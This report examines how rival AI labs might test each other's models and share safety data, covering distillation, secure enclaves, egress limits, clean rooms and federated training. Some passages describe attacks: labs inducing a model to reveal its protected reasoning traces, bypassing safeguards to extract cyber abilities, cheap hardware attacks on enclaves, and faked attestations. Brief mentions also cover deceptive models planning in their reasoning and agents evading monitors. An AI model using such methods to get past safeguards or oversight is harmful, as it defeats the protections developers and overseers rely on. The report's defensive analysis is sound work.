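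B would probably gain less from distillation than the companies in the table, because distillation mostly helps a weaker model learn from a stronger one. If B's model is about as good as A's, many of A's answers would teach it nothing. The danger is greatest in the areas where A is ahead, and a thorough safety test may well reveal those areas.

A query cap therefore works for short questions but not for large tests of agents. To check that a large test fits the purpose, A would have to read B's prompts, which B wants to keep secret. A joint venture's own staff could run the test and send B only the results, provided they did not later join B's training team.

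A's defences against distillation might also spoil the test. Anthropic looks for heavy traffic on a narrow range of tasks with repetitive prompts, a pattern that also fits many safety tests. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions defences that can make a copied model perform worse, and NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. If A's filters flagged B's test as copying, B might grade altered answers without knowing it. A could exempt B's account from the filters, but that would remove its defences against one of the few companies able to make full use of the answers.

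### Recovering what the API hides

Some researchers have used queries to learn things the owner did not mean to reveal. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others that recovered some of the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and later work that extracted part of a commercial language model. They also list "behavioural fingerprinting", or identifying a model from how it responds. These results fall well short of a full copy of a leading model, but they show that queries can reveal some information about the weights even when the weights stay on the server.

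The defences that providers described in 2026 mostly protect the chain of thought. Customers usually see a summary, while the API keeps the raw version protected so that the model can continue its reasoning in later requests. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this by inducing Claude to turn the protected record back into text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (July 2026) describes a similar campaign, in which the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

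Both companies then tightened their APIs. Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the conversation before the protected reasoning. OpenAI, which describes its approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, now discards the reasoning if a caller changes an earlier message. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the success rate of extraction attempts in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

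These are large improvements, though each company was measuring its own defences. OpenAI could test only the attacks it had thought of, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. Earlier in the year, one lab had tried different techniques on Claude in over twelve thousand requests, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

### Could a rival simply buy access?

B can already pay to use A's released models. If a safety agreement gives B the same access, it should add very little to what B could take. It might even reduce the risk, because the distillation campaigns hid behind thousands of fraudulent accounts, while a partner uses accounts that A knows about and can monitor. This argument seems right for released models with their usual safeguards.

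It works less well for unreleased models, which B cannot buy. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public, while seven Chinese labs tried to distill its public models. Choosing carefully who gets an account seems to help. But an account before the launch also lets B start copying earlier. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, so a determined copier starts almost as soon as a model becomes public. If B's test begins six weeks before the launch, B gets roughly a six-week head start and learns early how good the model is. That could matter in a close race, but most of the advantage disappears once A releases the model.

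Relaxing safeguards for testers creates a more lasting exposure. Testers often want a version that refuses less, because they can't learn much about a model's knowledge of weapons if it won't discuss them. OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some safeguards outside the model itself for their 2025 tests of each other's released models. The EU code also provides for access to versions with fewer safeguards where appropriate. Safeguards can hinder copying as well as misuse. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from its Fable model, gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. If A relaxed its safeguards for B, it would remove this obstacle and give B access to a version of the model that A may never sell to anyone. Hurel and colleagues recommend time-limited access for such testing, which would reduce what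 B could collect, but B would still know how to get dangerous answers out of the model after its access ended.

Visible reasoning traces would probably help a copier more than anything else A could add to the access it gives. O’Shei reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those given the exact traces did better than those given summaries. Testers want the traces too, because a model that intends to deceive may write out its plan before giving an innocent answer. O’Shei similarly objects to OpenAI's restrictions because the chain of thought, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Testers can't rely on public API access for this, since the labs have spent much of 2026 making sure that customers cannot get the raw traces.

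A could still limit how much it gives away. B's safety team might learn a great deal from a few hundred traces of suspicious cases, and those traces might be of little use for training. A could send summaries by default and let B's testers read the full trace of any answer that looked wrong, but only on A's own system and without being able to export it. B would then have to tell A which answers had worried its testers.

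## How do secure enclaves let two labs test a model that neither hands over?

If lab B tests lab A's model through an API, A keeps its weights, but B's prompts end up in A's logs. B could keep its prompts private by running the test on its own computers, but A would first have to send B the weights. The labs can instead run the test in a secure enclave, which even the machine's operator should be unable to read. A sends the enclave its encrypted weights, B sends its encrypted prompts, and the enclave releases only the results that both labs agreed to share.

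Ordinary encryption protects files stored on a disk or crossing the internet. But a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can work on them, and whoever runs the machine can then read its memory. Confidential computing uses enclaves to protect data and code during processing. Mathematical methods for computing directly on encrypted data could in principle do the same without special hardware, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, judges them too immature to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

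### What the hardware guarantees

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two guarantees that an enclave gives a cloud customer. Privacy means the cloud company cannot see the customer's data, and veracity means it cannot secretly run a different program and send back false results.

An enclave keeps data private by encrypting its memory. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. No software can read the key, so an operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

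Attestation lets a remote party verify which code an enclave is running, using a report signed by the hardware. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. For each layer of software, the report contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.

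Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is safe. If the program contains a line that sends B's prompts to A, the chip will still sign a genuine report for it. The basic guarantees also protect a single customer from a cloud company, while A and B need protection from each other. They can get it by agreeing on the program before either sends anything secret. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a program that takes two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the signed hash matches the program they have read, and only then type in their balances.

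### One evaluation from start to finish

A safety test is harder to arrange because each lab brings code as well as data, and the code may also be secret. Trask and colleagues built their procedure around PySyft, the non-profit OpenMined's open-source software, which handles the uploads and approvals.

A and B start by agreeing on the code. A supplies the program that runs its model, and B supplies the program that feeds in the prompts and grades the answers. Each can give the other a mock version of its model or test set, with the right format but invented contents, so that the two programs work together. Each lab then reads the other's program to check that it does not copy anything out.

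If A does not want B to see how it put the model together, it can black out the sensitive parts of its program. A checking tool confirms to B that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data, including B's prompts, over a network. B does not learn how A combined the functions. B can hide its grading method in the same way. At this stage each lab trusts its own reviewers to spot a leak in a long program, and both trust the people who wrote the approved list and the underlying software libraries.

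One of the labs then rents the machine and starts the enclave. That lab can switch the enclave off but gains no other privileges. Both labs have to trust the cloud host to keep the machine running and to keep intruders away from the hardware.

Next, each lab requests an attestation report from the enclave and checks it independently. The lab includes a fresh random number in its request so that nobody can answer with an old report. It traces the report's signature back to the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes in the report with the ones it expects. To get the expected hashes, it has to build the software from the published source code and produce a file that is identical bit for bit. If the build is not reproducible, the lab can tell that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one. A lab can leave the rebuilding to an auditor it trusts, and one honest rebuilder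 who publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

The labs cannot inspect the lowest layers of software in the processor, which are closed, so they have to trust the chip maker (Intel or AMD) for those and for the certificates. This software is at least the same for every customer, so a cloud host cannot install a special version to spy on one of them. The graphics chip that runs the model is a separate device and needs its own attestation, so the labs also have to trust its maker, Nvidia. If they use an outside attestation service instead of checking the signatures themselves, they have to trust its operator too.

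The labs send their secrets only at this point. When the enclave starts, it creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in the signed report. B can encrypt its prompts with that key so that only this enclave can read them. A can keep an encrypted copy of its weights in ordinary cloud storage and leave the decryption key with a key management service, which releases the key only to an enclave that presents the right report.

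A then has to trust whoever runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but a thief who took over A's administrator account could easily edit the release rule, and the cloud company could bypass it. A could run the service on its own machine, which removes those risks if A's engineers build it well. The safest place is inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. A security standard from RAND, an American research institute, effectively requires this for models dangerous enough to attract the most capable thieves.

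Once both labs have approved the job, the enclave decrypts the weights and prompts, runs the model and produces the results. The hardware turns off the tools programmers normally use to inspect a running program, so nobody can watch, and the labs may have trouble finding out why a job failed. They also have to trust that the operating system and libraries inside the enclave, which neither lab wrote, have no exploitable bugs.

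The results go to whichever lab the two named in advance, or to both, and the enclave shuts down. Its memory key disappears, so anything left behind stays unreadable. Lab A should then cancel the retired enclave's permission to fetch the key that decrypts the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise, because someone may later find a flaw in that version of the program and use it to reach the weights. Lab A should also delete the encrypted copy of the weights from cloud storage, because someone could steal it and try to decrypt it years later.

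Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud host and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's basic guarantees. This makes an enclave much safer than a machine whose operator can read what is on it. But the argument depends on the software having no serious flaws and on nobody tampering with the hardware.

### A rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined first tried the procedure with an AI lab in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The pilot ran on an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support confidential computing, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

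The participants, all on the same call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the job. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total, and the participants spent the rest reaching agreement. A later case study, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), gives a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

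In the pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture. This did no harm because the model was public, but lab A would not accept it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the pilot missed its main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets with an enclave.

### A real model in 2026

The first test of a company's confidential model took place in the summer of 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, written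 to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on Google's behalf in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is good evidence that the procedure can work with a real model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it found anything an ordinary test would have missed.

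An enclave could also let outsiders check a result without seeing the test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves that runs benchmarks and publishes signed results in a public registry. Users could then check that the model they are using is the one that passed. That check would also help lab B, because lab A could otherwise submit a well-behaved model for testing and release a different one.

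The 2026 pilot fell short of its own design in three ways, all of which Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini's software included proprietary components that Google's engineers could not replace with open-source ones in the time they had, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. The enclave's operating system is open source, and outsiders have validated its build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

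Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI could not read and vouched for the attestation. The arrangement protected Google's weights well from AVERI, but the secrecy of AVERI's prompts still depended a good deal on Google's honesty. AVERI knew about the unread code and accepted the arrangement. A rival lab would probably want a cloud that neither side owned, but neutral clouds are scarce. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three large providers that offer enclaves, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three build AI models or hold stakes in labs that do.

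The pilot was also small. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family, more than a year old by then, and it ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least thirteen such chips just to hold them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of chips as their next milestone. The 2024 pilot report warned that communication between chips in a cluster could reveal something about the model, a risk that a test on one chip cannot assess.

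### Looking inside the model

Both pilots tested only the models' answers. An enclave might be more valuable for white-box testing, because B's software could examine the model's internals without B holding them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, made an early case for this kind of protected access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics now agree that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, but it also notes a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

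*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, presents the most complete design. The design is for problems that black-box testing cannot reliably detect, such as abilities that the model suppresses or hazardous knowledge that its developer tried but failed to fully remove.

The design adds two layers to the enclave. The first is an instrumentation interface, a standard set of measurements that B may take inside the model. B might measure how strongly an internal signal responds to a question about weapons and compare that with the model's answer. The interface returns the measurement but not the weights. The second layer is governed egress, which checks and limits everything that leaves the enclave.

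The design also has three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so a lab that rejects one might accept another. For A and B, the obvious candidates would be a machine in A's data centre, one in B's, and one in an outside cloud.

According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the instrumentation layer. Therefore, no trial has yet tested the paper's analysis of how much a dishonest evaluator could extract.

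Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has a very similar design, which also combines an enclave with limited access to the model's internals and controls on what leaves the enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the design for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting and supplied the platform for a trial. The two designs may be the same work or successive versions of it, but the ICML abstract does not mention Pour Demain and Tinfoil's account does not mention ICML.

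Pour Demain's trial shows how much an enclave slows this kind of testing. The testers used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that copies a model's internal signals as each layer runs.

| How the model ran | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fast mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Slow mode, no inspection tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
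| Slow mode with inspection tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

In the fast mode, the graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions and rarely needs the main processor. The inspection tool cannot work during a replay, so it forces the slow mode, in which the processor sends each instruction separately. This creates much more traffic between the two chips, which an enclave has to encrypt. GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters running on eight chips, showed a similar pattern, slowing by 6.7% in the fast mode and 33.4% with the inspection tool.

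An inspected run inside an enclave took nearly five times as long as an ordinary run outside one. Most of the delay came from the slow mode, which B's testers would face even if A gave them the weights. Speed is therefore unlikely to stop two rich labs from testing this way. The bigger uncertainty is whether the measurements would reveal the model. Each layer's output depends on its input and weights, so a tester who collected enough raw signals might be able to work out some of the weights.

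### What may leave the enclave

Egress control limits or reviews what may leave a protected environment. The simplest kind is a cap on size, and it protects weights very well. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. If each job may send out at most a megabyte (10⁶ bytes), the number of jobs needed to leak the whole model is

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶.

At ten jobs a day, a million jobs would take about 274 years. Stealing a compressed copy that stores each weight in half a byte would still take 137 years. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, so the time needed to steal a real model would be of the same order of magnitude.

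The cap barely protects short secrets. A sentence that reveals a useful training method takes perhaps 200 bytes, so a single job could carry 5,000 of them. If the labs cut the cap to a kilobyte, leaking the weights would take a billion jobs, but each job could still carry five such sentences.

A can reduce this danger by keeping its design documents and training recipes out of the enclave, where B's program could leak them. A test of the finished model does not need them. But measurements of the model's internals may still reveal parts of its design, such as how it divides work among its components. Even a short output could leak many of A's best ideas, since they would fit in a paragraph.

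A size cap also restricts honest testers. Suppose a large model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 numbers for every word, at two bytes per number. The full internal record of one word would take up two megabytes, twice the cap, so B would have to do its analysis inside the enclave and export only the conclusions. The model's answers would also exceed the cap. If B's 20,000 exchanges from the earlier example produce 300 words each, the text would take up roughly 36 megabytes. B could still export the grades, which would take up only 20 kilobytes at one byte each.

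Grading inside the enclave would largely solve the problem of distillation, because B would never receive the answers. In AVERI's pilot, staff decrypted the answers and graded them outside the enclave. That was reasonable for a non-profit, but a rival lab could train on the answers. If the answers stay inside, a program must grade them, and human testers can't read a strange answer and ask why the model gave it.

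Limiting how fast data can leave is a possible compromise when people need to read the text. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to let outsiders examine models at intermediate stages of training. The assessors would read large amounts of raw reasoning on machines that the developer controls, with such a limit in place. This could help protect a secret spread over thousands of transcripts, but it would not stop an assessor from taking away a single good idea or remembering it.

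To keep short secrets from leaking, somebody has to check what the exported data contain. If A reads B's results before they leave the enclave, A may learn what B was testing for. If nobody reads them, B's program could disguise a message as grades, and 20 kilobytes of grades has room for about 100 sentences. The labs could agree to release only a two-digit average score for each of ten hazards. Twenty characters are too few for a useful sentence, but B would also learn very little from them about what went wrong. The more B needs to learn from a test, the more A has to rely on people reading code and results, as it would without an enclave.

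### Weaknesses in the hardware and software

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to ensure that reading an enclave's contents is no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". An enclave that is safe enough for one secret may therefore be too weak for a more valuable one.

Research in 2025 showed that some attacks on enclaves are cheap for anyone with physical access to the server. In October, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 and affected the current server enclaves of both Intel and AMD. In some cases it exposed the keys behind attestation, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. About a month earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham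 had published Battering RAM, which uses a device costing about $50 to attack machines with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks.

That reply makes sense for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, since the company guards its buildings and has little reason to steal its customers' data. It is less reassuring when the host is one of two rivals. If B hosted the enclave, its engineers would have A's weights in their own building, and cheap equipment might be enough to defeat the enclave's protection. If A hosted it, A could steal only B's prompts, which are less valuable and which B could replace with some effort. But A could also fake an attestation and have B test a safer model than the one A plans to sell. An outside cloud company avoids both problems if its technicians are honest and the labs can find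 one they both trust.

Other weaknesses require no physical access. Some systems keep their secrets in an enclave on the main processor and pass the heavy calculations, in disguised form, to an unprotected graphics chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned in 2025 that leaving the graphics chip unprotected was not airtight. In February 2026 researchers at Rutgers University showed that a widely used form of the disguise can fail completely, exposing the weights and defeating the checks on the results. ConfideAI, which sells protected AI services, calls this a design flaw rather than a bug and says its own systems are not affected. The finding does not apply to the OpenMined and AVERI pilots, which used graphics chips with their own enclaves.

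Engineers can also introduce weaknesses when they assemble a system, for example by leaving a debugging mode on, setting too loose a rule for releasing keys, or building the software on a machine that an intruder controls. ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing very difficult to use securely and says the field lacks mature software for releasing secrets only after attestation. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* is more encouraging about the effort involved, because newer enclaves can hold a whole virtual machine, so developers no longer have to write special programs for them. Companies already sell the technology. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, describes a service designed to hide customers' prompts even from the infrastructure operator.

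ANSSI's caution seems to conflict with the ICML paper's view that the technology is ready for production, but both could be right if the chips are ready and the software around them is not. The AVERI pilot suggests this, because its chips ran a real model without trouble, while Trask and colleagues reported gaps in the code, the builds and the attestation service. A and B could close most of those gaps with more engineering, but they would still need to decide whose building houses the machine and who may physically access it.

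## What do clean rooms and federated training add when labs share data?

Besides testing each other's models, labs A and B could combine their records. Suppose A bans a customer for asking about nerve agents, and the customer opens an account with B the next day. Neither lab can see the whole pattern from its own records. But those records contain customers' conversations and show where each lab's safeguards failed, so neither lab will simply send them to the other.

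Companies in other industries use clean rooms when they share data. Some drug companies have gone further and trained a model together while each kept its data in-house.

### Clean rooms made of software and of people

A data clean room is a cloud service in which companies combine their data and get back only agreed results. IAPP's *Data clean rooms* describes its use in advertising, where companies match their customer lists without seeing the identities behind them. A shop and a television network could learn how many people who saw an advert later bought the product. Software enforces the limits, usually by allowing only certain queries and withholding results on very small groups.

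These limits are easy to get wrong. If the shop can ask for the total spending of 1,000 people and then of 999 of them, the difference is the remaining person's spending. In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that a misused or badly configured clean room can become a serious privacy liability, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Questions Data Clean Room Privacy Promises*. PPC Land's *FTC warns data clean rooms not a privacy silver bullet* reports the FTC's point that using a clean room does not automatically prevent improper disclosure or use of consumer data. This matters for A and B because much of what they might share comes from their customers. If A has promised not to pass on customers' chats, it must still keep that promise when it uses a clean room. Running the clean room in a secure enclave would hide the data from the operator, but the labs would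 still have to choose safe questions.

A clean team is a group of people who review sensitive files for two rivals planning a merger. The rivals want to estimate the savings before the deal closes, but antitrust law restricts what they can show each other while they still compete. The team is made up of outside consultants, or employees who have no part in pricing or sales, and lawyers check its summary before managers see it. No software stops a team member from talking to a colleague, so the companies rely on signed promises, and often on keeping members out of certain jobs for a while if the deal fails.

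Clean-room development keeps a product's builders away from another firm's code. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used it to make a substitute for the start-up software in IBM's personal computer. One group studied IBM's program and described what it did, and programmers who had never seen the code wrote a new program from that description. Here too, people enforce the separation, and they record everything that passes between the groups.

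| Arrangement | What it prevents | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Data clean room | Partners seeing each other's individual records | Software, within rules that people set |
| Clean team | Managers seeing a rival's secrets before a merger | Promises, job restrictions and lawyers' review |
| Clean-room development | Builders copying code they have seen | Separate staff and written records |

Clean-room development could help prove what B "used" after testing A's model. If B's testers never discuss the model with B's training staff, and B records all communication between the two groups, B can show that a later advance was its own. A gap in the records would help A in court. But B has to enforce the separation on its own employees, and A has little ability to check that it does.

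### How federated training works

In federated training, each firm trains on its own data and shares only model updates. A central server sends every firm the same model. Each firm works out how the model's weights should change to fit its data better, and returns those changes. The server combines them, sends out the improved model and starts another round. If firm *k* has *n*ₖ records and proposes the change Δ*w*ₖ, a common rule is to give each record equal weight:

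Δ*w* = (*n*₁Δ*w*₁ + *n*₂Δ*w*₂ + …) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …).

The updates can still reveal a good deal about the data behind them. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that federated training gives no formal privacy guarantee on its own. Firms can add secure aggregation, which hides each update with random numbers. For every pair of firms, one adds a random number to its update and the other subtracts the same number. These numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates, so it can combine them without being able to read any single one.

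Secure aggregation doesn't protect two labs' updates from each other, because each lab can subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's exactly. With three labs, any two could work together to recover the third's. The method is therefore better suited to a large consortium than to a deal between two labs.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to a result, which limits how much the result can reveal about any one record. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by a single record. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

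Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A small ε means the result would look much the same with or without the record. The term δ allows for a very small chance that the limit fails.

Suppose five labs want to publish how many times their agents tried to get round a monitor last year, and the true total is 400. They choose ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. The standard method for a count, Laplace noise, then adds or subtracts a random amount averaging 1/ε, or 2. The labs might publish 398 or 403, which is close enough for most purposes. Since *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, a rival who thought there was a 50% chance that the total included a particular incident could raise that estimate from the published figure to at most 1.65 ÷ 2.65, or about 62%.

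This protects a single incident, but A may want to hide its whole record. If each lab can report up to 100 incidents, hiding one lab's whole record takes noise 100 times as large. The average error would then be 200 on a true total of 400, which makes the figure almost useless. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* treats protection of a participant's whole dataset as the usual aim in collaborative training. Such protection is much more practical for a million phones that each contribute very little than for five AI labs.

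### Ten drug companies train one model

The closest tested comparison is MELLODDY, a project in which ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained models together between 2019 and 2022. Each had spent decades measuring how small molecules act on proteins and cells. Most of the results were trade secrets, and the companies would not show them to each other.

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how each company's model combined a shared "trunk" with a private "head". The trunk learned general features of molecules from everyone's data, and the head used those features to predict the results of one company's own experiments. Only changes to the trunk left the company, so rivals could not learn from the head which diseases or proteins the company was working on. The companies also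 removed the names of their experiments before loading the data.

Every company kept its data in its own cloud account. Owkin, a French technology company, ran the central server, but an extra layer of masking kept it from reading even the combined update. An outside firm audited the platform and all the partners approved it. After that, at least three of the drug companies had to review any change to the code before it took effect. This gave the partners some of the control over the software that a joint board would have provided.

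The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. Most came from quick screening experiments and served as supporting data. The main prediction tasks used about 100 million. Computing for the final year's run cost about $1.2 million, which is little for companies of this size.

All ten companies improved their models, but only slightly. Oldenhof and colleagues report that joint training typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect model in classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% in estimating how active they are. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own classification scores at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, so a company that started at 0.70 would have reached about 0.712. The range of molecules about which the models could make confident predictions also grew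 by about 10%. Gains were markedly larger in predicting a drug's safety and how the body absorbs and processes it. Adding more data continued to improve the models, but each addition helped less.

Joint training also seems to have rewarded the partners unevenly. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, says in Amsen (2026), *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that companies contributing a lot of data got little out, while those contributing little got more. Secure aggregation makes this hard to correct because it hides what each partner contributed. Partners in a joint venture could negotiate their shares, though they would also struggle to value data they could not inspect.

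### What the shared model revealed

Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, tested how much a curious partner could learn from this kind of training. They split a public chemical database among ten simulated companies and tried to tell whether any of them had trained on a given molecule. They were right about 82% of the time using the combined updates and about 62% using only the finished trunk, compared with 50% for guessing.

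Secure aggregation hid which company had used the molecule as long as the same ten companies took part throughout. When one left midway, the traces of its molecules disappeared from the updates, which was enough to identify the owner. The shop in the earlier example learned one person's spending by a similar subtraction. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal rule that partners may join or leave only in groups. So the encryption needed a contract that made it harder for an unhappy partner to leave.

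Differential privacy would have protected a departing company in Pejo and colleagues' test, but the noise needed to bring ε down to 7.3 made the model useless. Even an ε of 7.3 is a weak guarantee, since it allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 1,500. With very little noise the model worked well, but ε was above 184,000, which guarantees practically nothing. A simpler measure, dropping the smallest changes from each update, reduced the more successful of the two attacks to guesswork without harming the model. It has no formal guarantee, so a better attack might still succeed. The simulated model was also far smaller than a typical industrial one, so the real leakage could be higher or lower.

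Publishing a trained model can also reveal its training data. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) found that outsiders could detect molecules in a model's training data just by querying the model. Molecules from rare classes, often the most valuable ones, were particularly exposed.

### Contracts, grants and later projects

MELLODDY was a publicly funded research project rather than a joint company. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists it as a grant-funded project that was also meant to produce a paid service for the rest of the industry. In the EU programme that succeeded MELLODDY's funder, the coordinator signs a grant agreement and the partners sign a consortium agreement with one another (IHI, 2022).

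MELLODDY is good evidence that rivals can train together under a contract, but weaker evidence that they would have needed a joint company without federated training. They might instead have shared nothing. Mathieu Galtier of Owkin, who coordinated the project, told Tech.eu (*EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery*, 2022) that people had long assumed competing drug companies could never work together on this scale. Public money also paid part of the cost.

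Later projects have produced larger gains. In October 2025 five companies, including AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, announced that they would jointly train OpenFold3, a public model that predicts how drugs and proteins fit together. They used 20,167 private structures. Apheris' *AbbVie, J and J to add proprietary data to AI protein model* reports that the share of drug positions the model predicted correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8% on 1,056 structures held back for testing. Apheris organises the project and sells the software, so it has an interest in these results.

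Unlike MELLODDY's results, which were measured against models each company had trained alone, these OpenFold3 figures measure improvement over the public model. The fairer comparison is with versions trained on a single company's structures, and Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* says the joint model beat all of those too. Perhaps the most convincing evidence is that three of the participants, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Bristol Myers Squibb, have joined AstraZeneca in a second project, on how tightly drugs bind to proteins.

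A separate Apheris network trains models of how the body absorbs and processes drugs, using more than 960,000 measurements. Apheris' *ADMET models you can trust on novel chemistry* reports a typical improvement for all five members. Members of both networks jointly own the resulting models by contract, with Apheris as a neutral organiser. They therefore share an important asset, as parents of a joint venture would, without setting up a company to hold it.

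Eli Lilly chose a more centralised arrangement for its TuneLab platform. It gives other companies access to its models and in return trains those models on their data. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies applied and Lilly had accepted only about 50, after interviews that assessed their scientific rigour. Lilly apparently thought it needed to choose its partners carefully even though it never receives their raw data.

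Federated training also takes a lot of organising. For OpenFold3, each company's security staff had to approve the software, and scientists from all five companies had to agree on a format and quality standard for data that none of them could inspect centrally. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes close to a month of training on 80 graphics chips, in rounds that could finish only when the slowest company had sent its update. A delay of 24 seconds per round adds more than three hours over 500 rounds.

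### Sharing misuse patterns, incidents and test questions

Misuse patterns are the safety data most like MELLODDY's. Every lab has large numbers of prompt and account activity records, which look fairly similar across labs. Several labs could train a shared trunk to recognise, say, attempts to split a weapons question into harmless-looking pieces. Each lab's private head would then apply its own rules on when to block or ban. The trunk and heads could form a small, separate model, so no lab would have to expose its main model's weights. *Private Hierarchical Clustering and Efficient Approximation* (2019) proposes something similar for computer security, in which companies would group signs of attack from their combined monitoring tools and see only a trimmed version of the joint result.

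Federated training may be too slow to keep up with misuse. MELLODDY ran its joint training once a year and the OpenFold3 project took almost ten weeks, while people who misuse AI models can change their methods in an afternoon. The trained model might also reveal too much about a lab's data. A rival could try to find out whether the data included a rare new trick used against that lab, and the drug research suggests that rare examples are the easiest to detect.

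Incident records are harder to share this way because serious incidents are few. If five labs had three serious incidents between them, adding noise with an average size of 2 would hide most of the information in the total. A joint model could also learn little from three examples. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where federated training helps when data are scattered across companies but not when too few experiments exist anywhere.

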